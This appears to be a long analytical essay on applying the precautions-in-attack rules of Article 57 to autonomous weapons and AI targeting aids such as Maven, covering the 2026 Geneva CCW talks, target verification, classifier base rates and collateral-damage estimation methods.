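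Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature helps because such objects change status slowly and look less like civilian objects. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that targets the kind of utility truck that soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of truck.

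Limits on time, area and number have different effects. In the invented case, 100 civilian vehicles drive through the search area every hour, and the force has enough munitions for 40 strikes. In tests, the weapon mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a radar. The last column uses an error rate of one in ten, in case the tests missed something, such as a local type of lorry.

| Limit | Civilian vehicles in view | Expected mistaken strikes, profile works as tested | Expected mistaken strikes, profile badly wrong |
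|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, three hours | 300 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Whole area, one hour | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Half the area, one hour | 50 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Whole area, three hours, at most ten strikes | 300 | 0.3 or slightly less | 10 at most |

A cap on the number of strikes barely helps if the weapon performs as tested, because a single mistaken strike is well within the cap. It matters when the profile is wrong, because it stops the weapon from repeating the same error 30 times. Armed forces do not know in advance which case applies, which is a good reason to have the cap.

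A time limit would also lose most of its benefit without a rule requiring a person to make a fresh assessment before reactivating the weapon. Three one-hour searches expose the same 300 vehicles as one three-hour search, but they allow two extra occasions for a person to review what happened and decide whether to continue. If a bad target profile has caused the weapon to hit lorries, someone should notice after the first hour.

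The ICRC cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent for such limits. The convention exempts from its ban certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each submunition is designed to engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Landmines are a less encouraging precedent. In the 1996 protocol, states tried fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active, but the next year most of them decided that these measures were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned those mines altogether.

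The limits would exclude some targets that can be lawful, such as a house that the enemy uses as a headquarters or a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross, because neither is military by nature. In a city, this could exclude most of what an attacker wants to hit. The ICRC replies that armed forces already use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, usually with no civilians present and almost always under human supervision. That is a fair point about current practice, but the ICRC also warns that armed forces are widening the range of targets and situations, so current practice may not support the argument for much longer.

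The dispute about Article 57 has little practical effect when the limits on a weapon are tight enough. If a weapon searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes and reacts only to incoming missiles, a person has effectively completed the analysis by the time it is activated, and Jensen and the ICRC should both be satisfied. They would disagree about a weapon that searches a town for six hours. Jensen could accept it if a review showed that the software performed every precaution well enough, while the ICRC would not accept it however good the test results were.

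### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed such limits for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of the mines protocol. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on a draft that left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker.

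The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025, version of 18 December) allows states to use lethal autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of armed conflict, including "precautions in attack", and says that compliance needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also says that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". This supports the ICRC's view of who bears the duty, but it does not exclude Jensen's view of how a person may carry it out.

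The draft then lists measures that states "should" take. They should have a human assess the legal obligations, and they should limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, make sure that it can be deactivated or can disable itself, and restrict its use to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". These are close to the limits the ICRC wanted, but the draft contains no numbers. A state could set a limit of ten minutes or ten days and still comply, as long as the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects.

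By July 2026, the draft no longer contained the restriction on targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, asked states to restore it by limiting targets to military objectives by nature, and to add a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, and urged states to keep several other parts, including the requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable.

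The group adopted its final report on 4 September, after heavy changes on the last day. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised the *Washington Post*'s account of that day for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of several safeguards, including the requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation, a reference to ethics and a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before a strike. The review requirement would have been hard to reconcile with autonomous weapons. If a person had to review each target after the weapon found it, the weapon would work as a decision-support system.

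The final report still contains a general requirement of human judgement and control, but states read it differently. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the references to judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. The group's chair also explained the limits of the definition of an autonomous weapon. It still covers a weapon if people give it a class of targets and the weapon selects which objects in that class to attack. The chair distinguished this from a specific group of targets that people have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The distinction is useful for Article 57 because a commander who has picked out one formation can verify it before launch, while a commander who has specified "enemy lorries" has not verified the particular objects the weapon will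 attack.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the group's progress, but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

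The member states met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The wording weakened over the week. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

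The group of experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028. The states will wait until the drafting is complete to decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, the legal news service Jurist reported. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that it contained no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

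The conference therefore did not settle whether a person must judge each possible strike in advance, or how long and how widely a weapon may search before someone has to look again. For now, each state decides these questions for its own forces and can change its answers quickly. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. As 谭 reported, that directive contains provisions on human judgement similar to those the diplomats deleted in Geneva. The government had not published a new version by late September.

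## Verifying the target

Before an attack, someone has to conclude that the target is a military objective, usually on incomplete evidence. Verification is probably the part of Article 57 closest to what software already does, since much of it is comparing images, coordinates and records. The difficult part is deciding what to do when these conflict or when there are none.

The procedure needs four inputs. Sensor data show what is at the location now. A target database lists the places that the force believes to be military, ideally with the reasons. A no-strike list is a military database of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that troops may not attack without special authority. The fourth input is the age of each record. The output is a decision to proceed, look again or stop. "Proceed" only means moving on to choosing a weapon and forecasting civilian harm.

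A basic version might have four rules:

1. If the no-strike list or another current source indicates that the object is protected, stop and refer the case to a person.
2. If no current evidence indicates that the object is military, look for some, and stop if none turns up.
3. If another feasible check could change the answer, carry it out before going further.
4. If the remaining doubt is small enough, proceed. Otherwise, stop.

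An object's absence from the no-strike list is not evidence that it is military, because the list can omit civilian objects such as schools. "Small enough" also needs a value, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone can set one.

### The presumption of civilian status

Rule 2 expresses a presumption that people and objects are civilian. Additional Protocol I contains such a presumption for people in Article 50 and for houses and schools in Article 52. In its 2015 manual, the US Department of Defense denied that customary law contained any such presumption. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilians. Academics and politicians severely criticised this position, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International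 Law.

In July 2023, the department reversed its position, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. They may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and respect their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. Good faith requires "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, so speculation is not enough. Under the manual, a commander may not conclude that someone is a lawful target merely because he is a man of military age.

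In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, Voss (2023) doubts that the reversal changes much. The old text already ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", so an attack seems to require the same evidence as before. The United States had also accepted the presumption for objects when it ratified the amended mines protocol in 1999. Voss allows that people may reason differently when they start by assuming that a stranger is protected.

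In software, the presumption of civilian status determines what the program returns when it has no useful data. A classifier whose only labels are "barracks" and "depot" will assign one of them to a school. To respect the presumption, it also needs the labels "civilian" and "unknown", and the rest of the system must treat anything labeled "unknown" as protected.

Some lawyers think the department went too far. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of commentaries from the US military academy at West Point, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts argue that the treaty's rule applies only once there is doubt, whereas the manual tells soldiers to begin by treating everything around them as civilian. William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer writing in the same series, found this persuasive. He noted that Britain reads the treaty rule even more narrowly, as applying only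 to substantial doubt, but he still considered the 2023 revision an improvement. The objection seems weaker for an uncrewed weapon searching for targets, which can hold fire without endangering a crew, but it remains strong for a weapon that protects a base from incoming missiles.

The 2023 revision also added six examples of precautions for verifying a target. Most translate fairly well into software, although each can fail.

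| Precaution in the manual | What software could do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Review how accurate and reliable the information is | Trace each claim to its source and date | Five reports repeat one mistaken source |
| Check the location against no-strike and sensitive-site lists | Compare coordinates, with a margin for error | The list omits the place or puts it in the wrong street |
| Review approved targets at reasonable intervals and after new information | Suspend old approvals and reopen a case when a report arrives | Someone renews the approval without looking |
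| Gather more information, for example by visual identification | Request a new image | Cloud or camouflage hides the object |
| Confirm during the attack that this is the intended target | Match the live view with a stored image | It is the intended building, but the enemy left long ago |
| Send a communication that prompts a reaction, such as ordering a ship to stop | Transmit the message and record the response | The crew does not receive or understand it |

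The manual requires "feasible precautions", while the treaty requires attackers to do "everything feasible". Members of Congress criticised the department for leaving out the word "all". The difference would affect rule 3. A programmer who followed the treaty would keep the procedure running until no useful and feasible check remained, but one who followed the manual's wording might think a single check was enough.

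American targeting practice leaves a similar gap. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether American forces vetted targets before their 2026 strikes on Iran, though a former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Software could close the gap by blocking any target without a vetting record from moving forward.

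### How much certainty is enough

Under the manual, how sure a commander must be varies with the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham, also in the Lieber Institute's series, quote similar ICRC guidance that the standard must reflect the certainty "that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances". For Schmitt, the central question is when uncertainty about a target makes an attack unlawful. He concludes, and Boothby agrees, that no single threshold fits every case and that the attacker must be confident enough in the circumstances.

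Those factors resemble the terms of a standard expected-value calculation. Suppose a force considers a mistaken attack *k* times as bad as letting a real target go. Attacking then has the better expected result when the probability that the target is military is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 80 percent when *k* is 4 and 90 percent when *k* is 9. Because *k* rises with the number of people in the building and falls with the value of the target, the threshold does too, which fits the idea that no single threshold suits every attack.

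The formula also gives some answers that the law should reject. If the target is so valuable that missing it would be twice as bad as a mistaken attack, the threshold falls to 33 percent, and the force would attack something that it thinks is probably civilian. A commander could hardly do that while honestly believing that the target is military. The good-faith requirement therefore seems to set a minimum above 50 percent, however valuable the target, but how far above is unsettled.

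Voss does not think anyone can set the acceptable level of doubt before an operation, because it depends so heavily on the situation, and says that in practice people weigh the factors by intuition and experience. This is a serious problem for an autonomous weapon, whose users have to set the level beforehand or leave a formula to do it. Good faith is also a difficulty, since a program has no beliefs. Boothby provisionally places the obligation on the people who buy, test, develop, install, activate and monitor the system, and on their commanders. On this view, an engineer who knew that a classifier confused buses with missile launchers in the rain, and said nothing, would be part of the failure.

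A threshold also works only if the probability that the program compares with it is accurate. Katie Livingstone reported in Air Force Times in 2026 that an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while giving its answers a confidence score of 90 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the program would have accepted its typical answer, although about three in four were wrong. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the case, blamed the training data. Before using any score as a probability, a force has to test whether objects that score 80 percent are military about 80 percent of the time, and repeat the test for each kind of terrain and weather.

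When doubt remains and there is nobody to ask, an autonomous weapon should hold fire, and look again if it has time. A military objection is that an enemy who learns of this rule will create doubt on purpose, for example by parking missile launchers beside houses. The attacker would lose some targets that way, but a person with better information could still take over those cases.

### When lawful targets are rare

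An accurate classifier can still miss an 80 percent threshold, because most of the objects a sensor detects are civilian. Suppose a drone observes 10,000 objects, of which 2 percent, or 200, are lawful targets. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. It flags 180 real targets and 490 of the other 9,800 objects, so about 27 percent of its 670 flags are correct.

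A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent is thus wrong in almost three flags out of four. The false-alarm rate is the share of civilian objects that the classifier flags. The commander needs to know what share of the flagged objects are civilian, and that also depends on how rare targets are. If earlier intelligence had narrowed the search to an area where 30 percent of the objects were lawful targets, the same classifier's flags would be right 89 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent in an area where 0.2 percent were lawful targets. A good test result from a military training ground may therefore be a poor guide to how often the flags will be right in a town, where targets may be much rarer.

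A second check can greatly reduce false identifications. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 162 of the 180 real targets and only about 25 of the 490 false ones, so about 87 percent of the remaining flags are right. The military disadvantage is that the two checks together miss 38 of the 200 targets, while the first alone missed 20.

The value of a second check depends mostly on how independent it is of the first. If both draw on the same database, the second repeats the first one's answers and adds nothing. In many other cases, the checks share only some of their mistakes. The table assumes that the second check repeats a given share of the first one's false flags and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the rest.

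| Second check | Real targets still flagged | Other objects still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Fully independent | 162 | 25 | 87% |
| Repeats one in ten of the false flags | 162 | 71 | 70% |
| Repeats half of the false flags | 162 | 257 | 39% |
| Uses the same database | 180 | 490 | 27% |

Even a small overlap in mistakes removes much of the benefit. If one mistake in ten is shared, the flags no longer reach the 80 percent threshold. Human review can have the same weakness. An analyst who looks at the same image with the classifier's label already on it is a less independent check than one who studies a different source without knowing the classifier's result. A record of the source behind each check is useful for an audit, because two people may approve a target based on the same old report.

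### What the Maven Smart System does

The best-known software of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American military uses to find and manage targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the research institute CSIS, traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military work. The data company Palantir became the main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018.

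Maven's computer-vision models search drone and satellite video for objects such as vehicles and mark possible targets on the user's screen with yellow boxes. The system combines these detections with radar, intercepted signals, documents and other material on one map. Analysts can confirm or correct the labels. A user can then select a detected target, compare the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, and order the strike in the same program. Language models answer questions about uploaded documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Maven is a decision-support system because a person still decides on the attack.

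The early versions of Project Maven worked badly. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first algorithms, sent to Somalia, judged each frame of video separately, so labels flickered on and off as an object crossed the screen. The team also had to decide whether to mark a person with a hollow box or a solid blob, because a blob could hide whether the thing on someone's shoulder was a weapon. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. During one live raid, though, an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes whom every human analyst had missed.

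The usual public figures for Maven's accuracy date from 2024, when Bloomberg published Pentagon data that Air Force Times later repeated. The data showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary of the findings, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the system did worse elsewhere.

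No newer percentage appears to be public. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, claims "high accuracy" for its models. The agency also has formal evaluation criteria and a standard information sheet for each model, and it had accredited two models by 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated the agency's integration of Maven in February 2026, but the report is classified (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). By most accounts, Maven has improved dramatically since 2024, so the 60 percent figure is probably too low for the current system, though it is impossible to tell by how much.

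Even an up-to-date accuracy figure would not distinguish missed targets from false alarms. A classifier that labelled all 10,000 objects in the example "not a target" would be right 98 percent of the time while missing every target. If Maven gets 40 percent of objects wrong, it matters whether it misses tanks or mistakes farm lorries for tanks, because only the second kind of error leads to attacks on civilians. To judge whether a flagged object is really a target, a commander needs the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common targets are in that place.

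Officials have said more about speed. NGA's director said that one unit's targeting work in an exercise had gone from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency said that delays in producing detections had fallen by 80 percent in a year. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 afterwards. If each independent check took ten minutes, checking 5,000 targets would take 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding, and people who lack time to check may come to rely on the machine's answer.

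Maven brings many sources and programs into one system, which is convenient but makes independent checks harder to recognise. In 2024, the American command for the Middle East fed its version from 179 data sources. Any that copy the same entry are not independent checks on it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems by September 2026. The following month, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Analysts save a lot of time when they no longer have to copy detections between programs, but they may also have fewer chances to notice when two programs disagree, unless Maven displays the disagreement and the origin of each entry.

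### What a classifier cannot see

A classifier recognises shapes, heat and movement, but an object's legal status depends on what it contributes to military action. A truck looks the same whether it carries shells or food, and a building can change from a headquarters into a school while looking the same from outside. An object's purpose, which in targeting law means its intended future use, may not be visible at all.

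An American raid in Syria shows how a correct detection can still leave the target unverified. In October 2019, special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle but could not determine who was inside.

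Better image recognition would not have answered that question, and in the few minutes of a raid there may be no other source of information. A force usually has more time to verify a building. The building may be in its target database for years before an attack, which gives the force plenty of time to check whether the entry is still accurate.

The simplest safeguard is to give each database entry an expiry date. Suppose a database contains 10,000 military buildings and 2 percent of them switch to civilian use each year. After ten years without review, about 18 percent of the entries, or 1,800, would be wrong. If analysts checked every building once a year, about 100 would be wrong at any given time. They would need to check 27 buildings a day, which at 20 minutes each is about nine hours of work and feasible for a large military. The expiry period should be shorter for a requisitioned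 hotel than for a naval radar. It should also run from the last time somebody observed the building, not the last time somebody edited the file. Otherwise, correcting a spelling mistake would make a ten-year-old observation look new.

Software can also compare old and new satellite images for signs that a building's use has changed, such as a new wall, a playground or buses every morning. Suppose such a program catches 80 percent of the 200 buildings that change use in a year, but also raises an alarm for 10 percent of the 9,800 others because of shadows or repairs. It would flag 160 real changes and 980 false ones, so only 14 percent of its alarms would be right. The target classifier is right more often, but a false alarm from this program is far less harmful because it only takes up 20 minutes of an analyst's time and delays an attack. A program that can only stop attacks can therefore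 be allowed to make many more errors than one that proposes them.

The comparison would still miss 40 buildings whose use changed without visible signs. A program could find some of these by searching public maps, business directories, local news and social media, in the local language, for signs of a school, clinic or shelter at each location. The school in Minab, Iran, that an American missile struck in February 2026, apparently because of outdated intelligence, had its own website. If such searches found half of the 40 buildings, 20 wrong entries would remain out of 200.

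Searches would work less well in a village with no internet connection, or where families had moved into an empty barracks the week before. An enemy could also invent a clinic online to protect a depot. A person should look more closely at any suspicious clinic, which takes little effort unless the enemy invents hundreds of them. Leins and Durham raise the related problem of data from private companies. A commander who relies on a commercial satellite image may not be able to tell whether someone has tampered with it, and it is unclear who is responsible for its accuracy. The target record should therefore include the image's date, origin and processing history along with the image.

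## Choosing the means, timing and target that harm civilians least

After verifying a target, a force must still decide how and when to attack it, and whether another target would serve the same purpose. Article 57 requires attackers to choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm as far as feasible. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians.

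One commentary on the treaty reduced the duty on means and methods to accurate bombing in populated areas. Quéguiner considers this much too narrow and gives examples of other things an attacker can change. In 2003, American forces tried to bomb targets in Iraqi cities at night, when people had left the streets. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots attacking bridges in towns were advised to approach from a direction in which a bomb that missed would probably fall into the river. The coalition also gave up a landing at Kuwait City, partly because it would have meant fighting among civilians. A program that compares only weapons would not consider any of these options.

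Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker may forgo a precaution because of its price. In its 2015 manual, the US Department of Defense listed the cost of a precaution in "time, resources, or money" among the relevant circumstances. *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* rejects the reference to money but accepts that a force may save a scarce weapon for an attack in which it would make more difference. On this view, software that recommends weapons should take into account how many the force has left and what else it may need them for, but not their price.

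### Whether "similar advantage" limits both duties

The words "similar military advantage" appear only in Article 57(3), on the choice between targets. If two targets do not offer a similar advantage, that clause does not apply. Suppose a force wants to close a supply road. Destroying a bridge in a town would close the road for ten days, with five expected civilian deaths. Destroying a bridge in open country would close it for nine days, with almost none. Nine days is surely similar to ten, so the force must choose the country bridge. If destroying the country bridge would close the road for only two days, Article 57(3) would allow the force to attack the town bridge, but the force would still have to justify the five expected deaths under the proportionality rule.

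The text does not support reading the same condition into the duty on means and methods, which would mean that an attacker only had to compare weapons that work equally well. The treaty limits that duty with the word "feasible", which brings in military considerations but does not give them priority. An attacker therefore cannot dismiss a weapon just because it is slightly less likely to succeed, and has to ask whether the lower chance of success is acceptable given how many civilians the weapon would spare. The study group treats precautions as the rule and infeasibility as an exception.

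American planners use wording closer to the narrow reading. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instructions for forecasting civilian harm, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), include the question of whether a different weapon or method would reduce the damage "yet still accomplish the mission". This makes success a condition but doesn't specify how likely success must be. A planner could reasonably say that a weapon with an 85 percent chance of success would accomplish the mission, even if another had a 95 percent chance.

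### The choice as a calculation

A programmer could write the choice as a constrained minimisation. The program would look for the option with the lowest expected civilian harm among those whose chance of success is close enough to the best available. If *h*(*x*) is the expected harm from option *x*, *p*(*x*) its chance of success, *p*\* the best chance that any option offers and *t* the tolerated loss, the problem is:

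minimise *h*(*x*) subject to *p*(*x*) ≥ *p*\* − *t*

In an invented case, a force wants to destroy a headquarters next to an office building. It has three options.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A: large weapon, by day | 95% | 6 |
| B: small weapon, by day | 90% | 2 |
| C: small weapon, at night | 85% | 0.3 |

If the force tolerates no loss of success, only A qualifies. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, B qualifies too and the program chooses it. With a tolerance of 10 points, the program chooses C. Changing only the tolerance reduces expected deaths from 6 to 2 to 0.3.

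A spreadsheet could solve this problem, and ordinary optimisation software could handle thousands of options, but the law does not set the tolerance. Over 100 such attacks, choosing B over A would prevent 400 civilian deaths and cause five more attacks to fail, or 80 deaths prevented for each additional failure. Choosing C over B would prevent another 170 deaths and cause another five failures, or 34 deaths prevented for each. A commander who insists on A therefore treats one failed attack on a headquarters as worse than 80 civilian deaths, which would be very hard to defend for an ordinary headquarters.

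Like the serious-cost rule for waiting, a fixed tolerance does not account for how much a precaution reduces civilian harm. With a tolerance of 10 points, the program would give up a tenth of its targets to reduce expected deaths from 0.02 to 0.01, but would not give up 11 points to save 50 people. The programmer could avoid this by setting the number of civilian lives that must be saved to justify each lost target, but somebody would have to choose that number. Some members of the study group suggested a large survey asking military operators and civilians at what point they would consider casualties excessive. The answers could inform military doctrine, but they would not settle what the law requires.

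Counting only deaths is another simplification, since incidental harm includes injuries and damage to civilian objects. The study group would also count an object's loss of function, harm to involuntary human shields, and harm to wounded soldiers and military medics. It was less sure about mental injury, which several members would count only if it is measurable and clearly results from a particular attack. If option B killed two people and option D killed one but cut off a town's water for a week, the program could not rank them unless it had some way to compare deaths with the loss of water.

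### What happens if people sleep in the building

Option C is attractive because the force believes the office building is empty at night. But suppose families whose homes were destroyed have moved in, and a night attack would kill four people on average.

| Tolerated loss of success | Choice if the building is empty at night | Choice if families sleep there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | A, 6 deaths | A, 6 deaths |
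| 5 points | B, 2 deaths | B, 2 deaths |
| 10 points | C, 0.3 deaths | B, 2 deaths |

C is now worse than B in both respects, so the program would not choose it at any tolerance. But a program still using the old figure would choose C with a tolerance of 10 points. The force would believe it had taken the most careful option, but would kill twice as many people as with B.

The force can make a good choice without being certain about the building. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that families sleep there, C has 1.41 expected deaths and is still better than B. C remains better until that chance reaches about 46 percent. If the force first found out whether families sleep there, it would use C if the building were empty and B if it were not, and expected deaths would fall to 0.81. In 100 such attacks, checking the building would save about 60 lives. If a drone could check by watching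 the building for one evening, the check would probably itself be a feasible precaution.

Errors in the estimates matter most when they affect some options more than others. If the true figures were double all three original estimates, the deaths would be 12, 4 and 0.6, and the program would still make the same choice at every tolerance. But an error in the night-time figure alone can reverse the ranking. The chances of success are also estimates, and if they could easily be wrong by five percentage points, the program might exclude a weapon over a difference that does not exist.

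Which options the program compares may matter more than any of these numbers. Suppose the force can use C and, if it fails, repeat it the next night. If the attempts are independent and the enemy stays, the chance of success is almost 98 percent, with about 0.35 expected deaths if the building is empty. This gives a higher chance of success and fewer expected deaths than A, so even a commander who would accept no reduction in the chance of success would have to prefer it. If families sleep in the building, two attempts with B would have a 99 percent chance of success and 2.2 expected deaths, which is also better than A. Repeating an attack would not work against an enemy who moves after the first one, but for a fixed target, a program that compares only single attacks could recommend a much more harmful option for no military reason.

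### How American planners estimate the harm

The figures in the example are invented, but American planners produce similar ones with a standard method. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) replaced separate 2007 documents on estimating harm and on no-strike policy. The 2015 edition, which is no longer in force, describes the method in detail. According to a course outline from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), the current edition dates from July 2024, and analysts qualify to use the method after a five-day course.

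Planners first confirm that someone has positively identified the target. If nobody has, the process stops. They then draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilians and civilian or protected objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can stop the assessment. If they find any, the estimate is "high" and they usually go to the next level, where they accept more restrictions on the weapon to shrink the hazard area.

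| Level | What planners assume | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional American weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Any guided weapon of a general type | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and way of delivering it | That choice, or a guided warhead with a smaller hazard area |
| 4 | Further limits on how the weapon is used, with civilians sheltering in buildings | The weapon with those limits |
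| 5 | Some civilians may be hurt, so planners estimate how many | An attack within the casualty limit then in force |

Some cases, such as a building with both military and civilian uses, need a casualty estimate whatever the results at the other levels. Planners count everyone inside such a building as a civilian unless they have more specific information.

The method helps planners find an acceptable way to attack, but not necessarily the least harmful one. The stated aim at level 3 is to reach a low estimate with as few restrictions as possible, because each restriction makes the mission riskier. People can still be hurt when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the hazard area ends where an unprotected person standing in the open would have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. The difference between an acceptable attack and the least harmful one matters little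 if the nearest house is a kilometre away, but it matters more at level 5, where planners expect casualties and compare the estimate with a limit. An estimate below the limit does not show that they looked for a way to reduce it further.

Planners estimate casualties by multiplying the floor area inside the hazard area by the number of people they expect per 1,000 square feet, and then by a casualty factor of either 1 or 0.25. For example, if an office building has 10,000 square feet inside the hazard area, with two people expected per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.1 at night, a factor of 0.25 gives an estimate of five casualties by day and 0.25 at night. If families have moved in and the true night-time density is four people per 1,000 square feet, the night-time estimate should be ten casualties, or 40 times as many.

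The densities come from tables that list typical figures for each kind of building and time of day. If an analyst classifies a building as an office, the estimate for a strike at night uses the night-time figure for offices, even if people are sleeping there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to use better information when they have it, such as observations of when people come and go. The Joint Chiefs also require analysts to warn the commander of the added risk if they cannot base the estimate on an image less than 90 days old. Even an image that meets this limit may be out of date if people are fleeing the city.

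Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated civilian deaths for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that his team had used historical census figures. He suggested using aggregated mobile phone data to see when people are in an area. This data could show that an office building is full at night. But young children rarely carry phones, and a phone network may stop working during a war, so a program should not treat the absence of phones as evidence that a building is empty.

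The method also leaves out several sources of harm:

- People who happen to walk or drive past, unless planners can predict with reasonable certainty that they will be there.
- Weapons that malfunction or miss for unknown reasons.
- Secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off ammunition that the enemy has stored.

The method also does not cover tank guns or most aircraft guns. In urgent cases, aircrew or ground observers may make a quick verbal estimate, which the Joint Chiefs describe as a degraded version of the method that adds risk.

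In March 2017, an American strike in Mosul targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The commander who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused if he or she had known.

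The Joint Chiefs warn against presenting a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". Users of an optimisation program could easily miss that warning. If the program displays 2.0 deaths for one option and 2.3 for another, a user may think the first is safer, even though a single change in the assumed density could reverse the order. It would be better to display a range for each option and mark the two as tied.

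### The rise and end of the casualty cut-off

For years, American planners compared the casualty estimate with a number called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Defense Daily traces its origin to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, recalled that a military lawyer stopped the attack because nobody could prove that the four people with Omar were not civilians. Omar escaped. Several months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that commanders could act without repeating the argument.

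The limit was 30 civilian casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on the target. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander.

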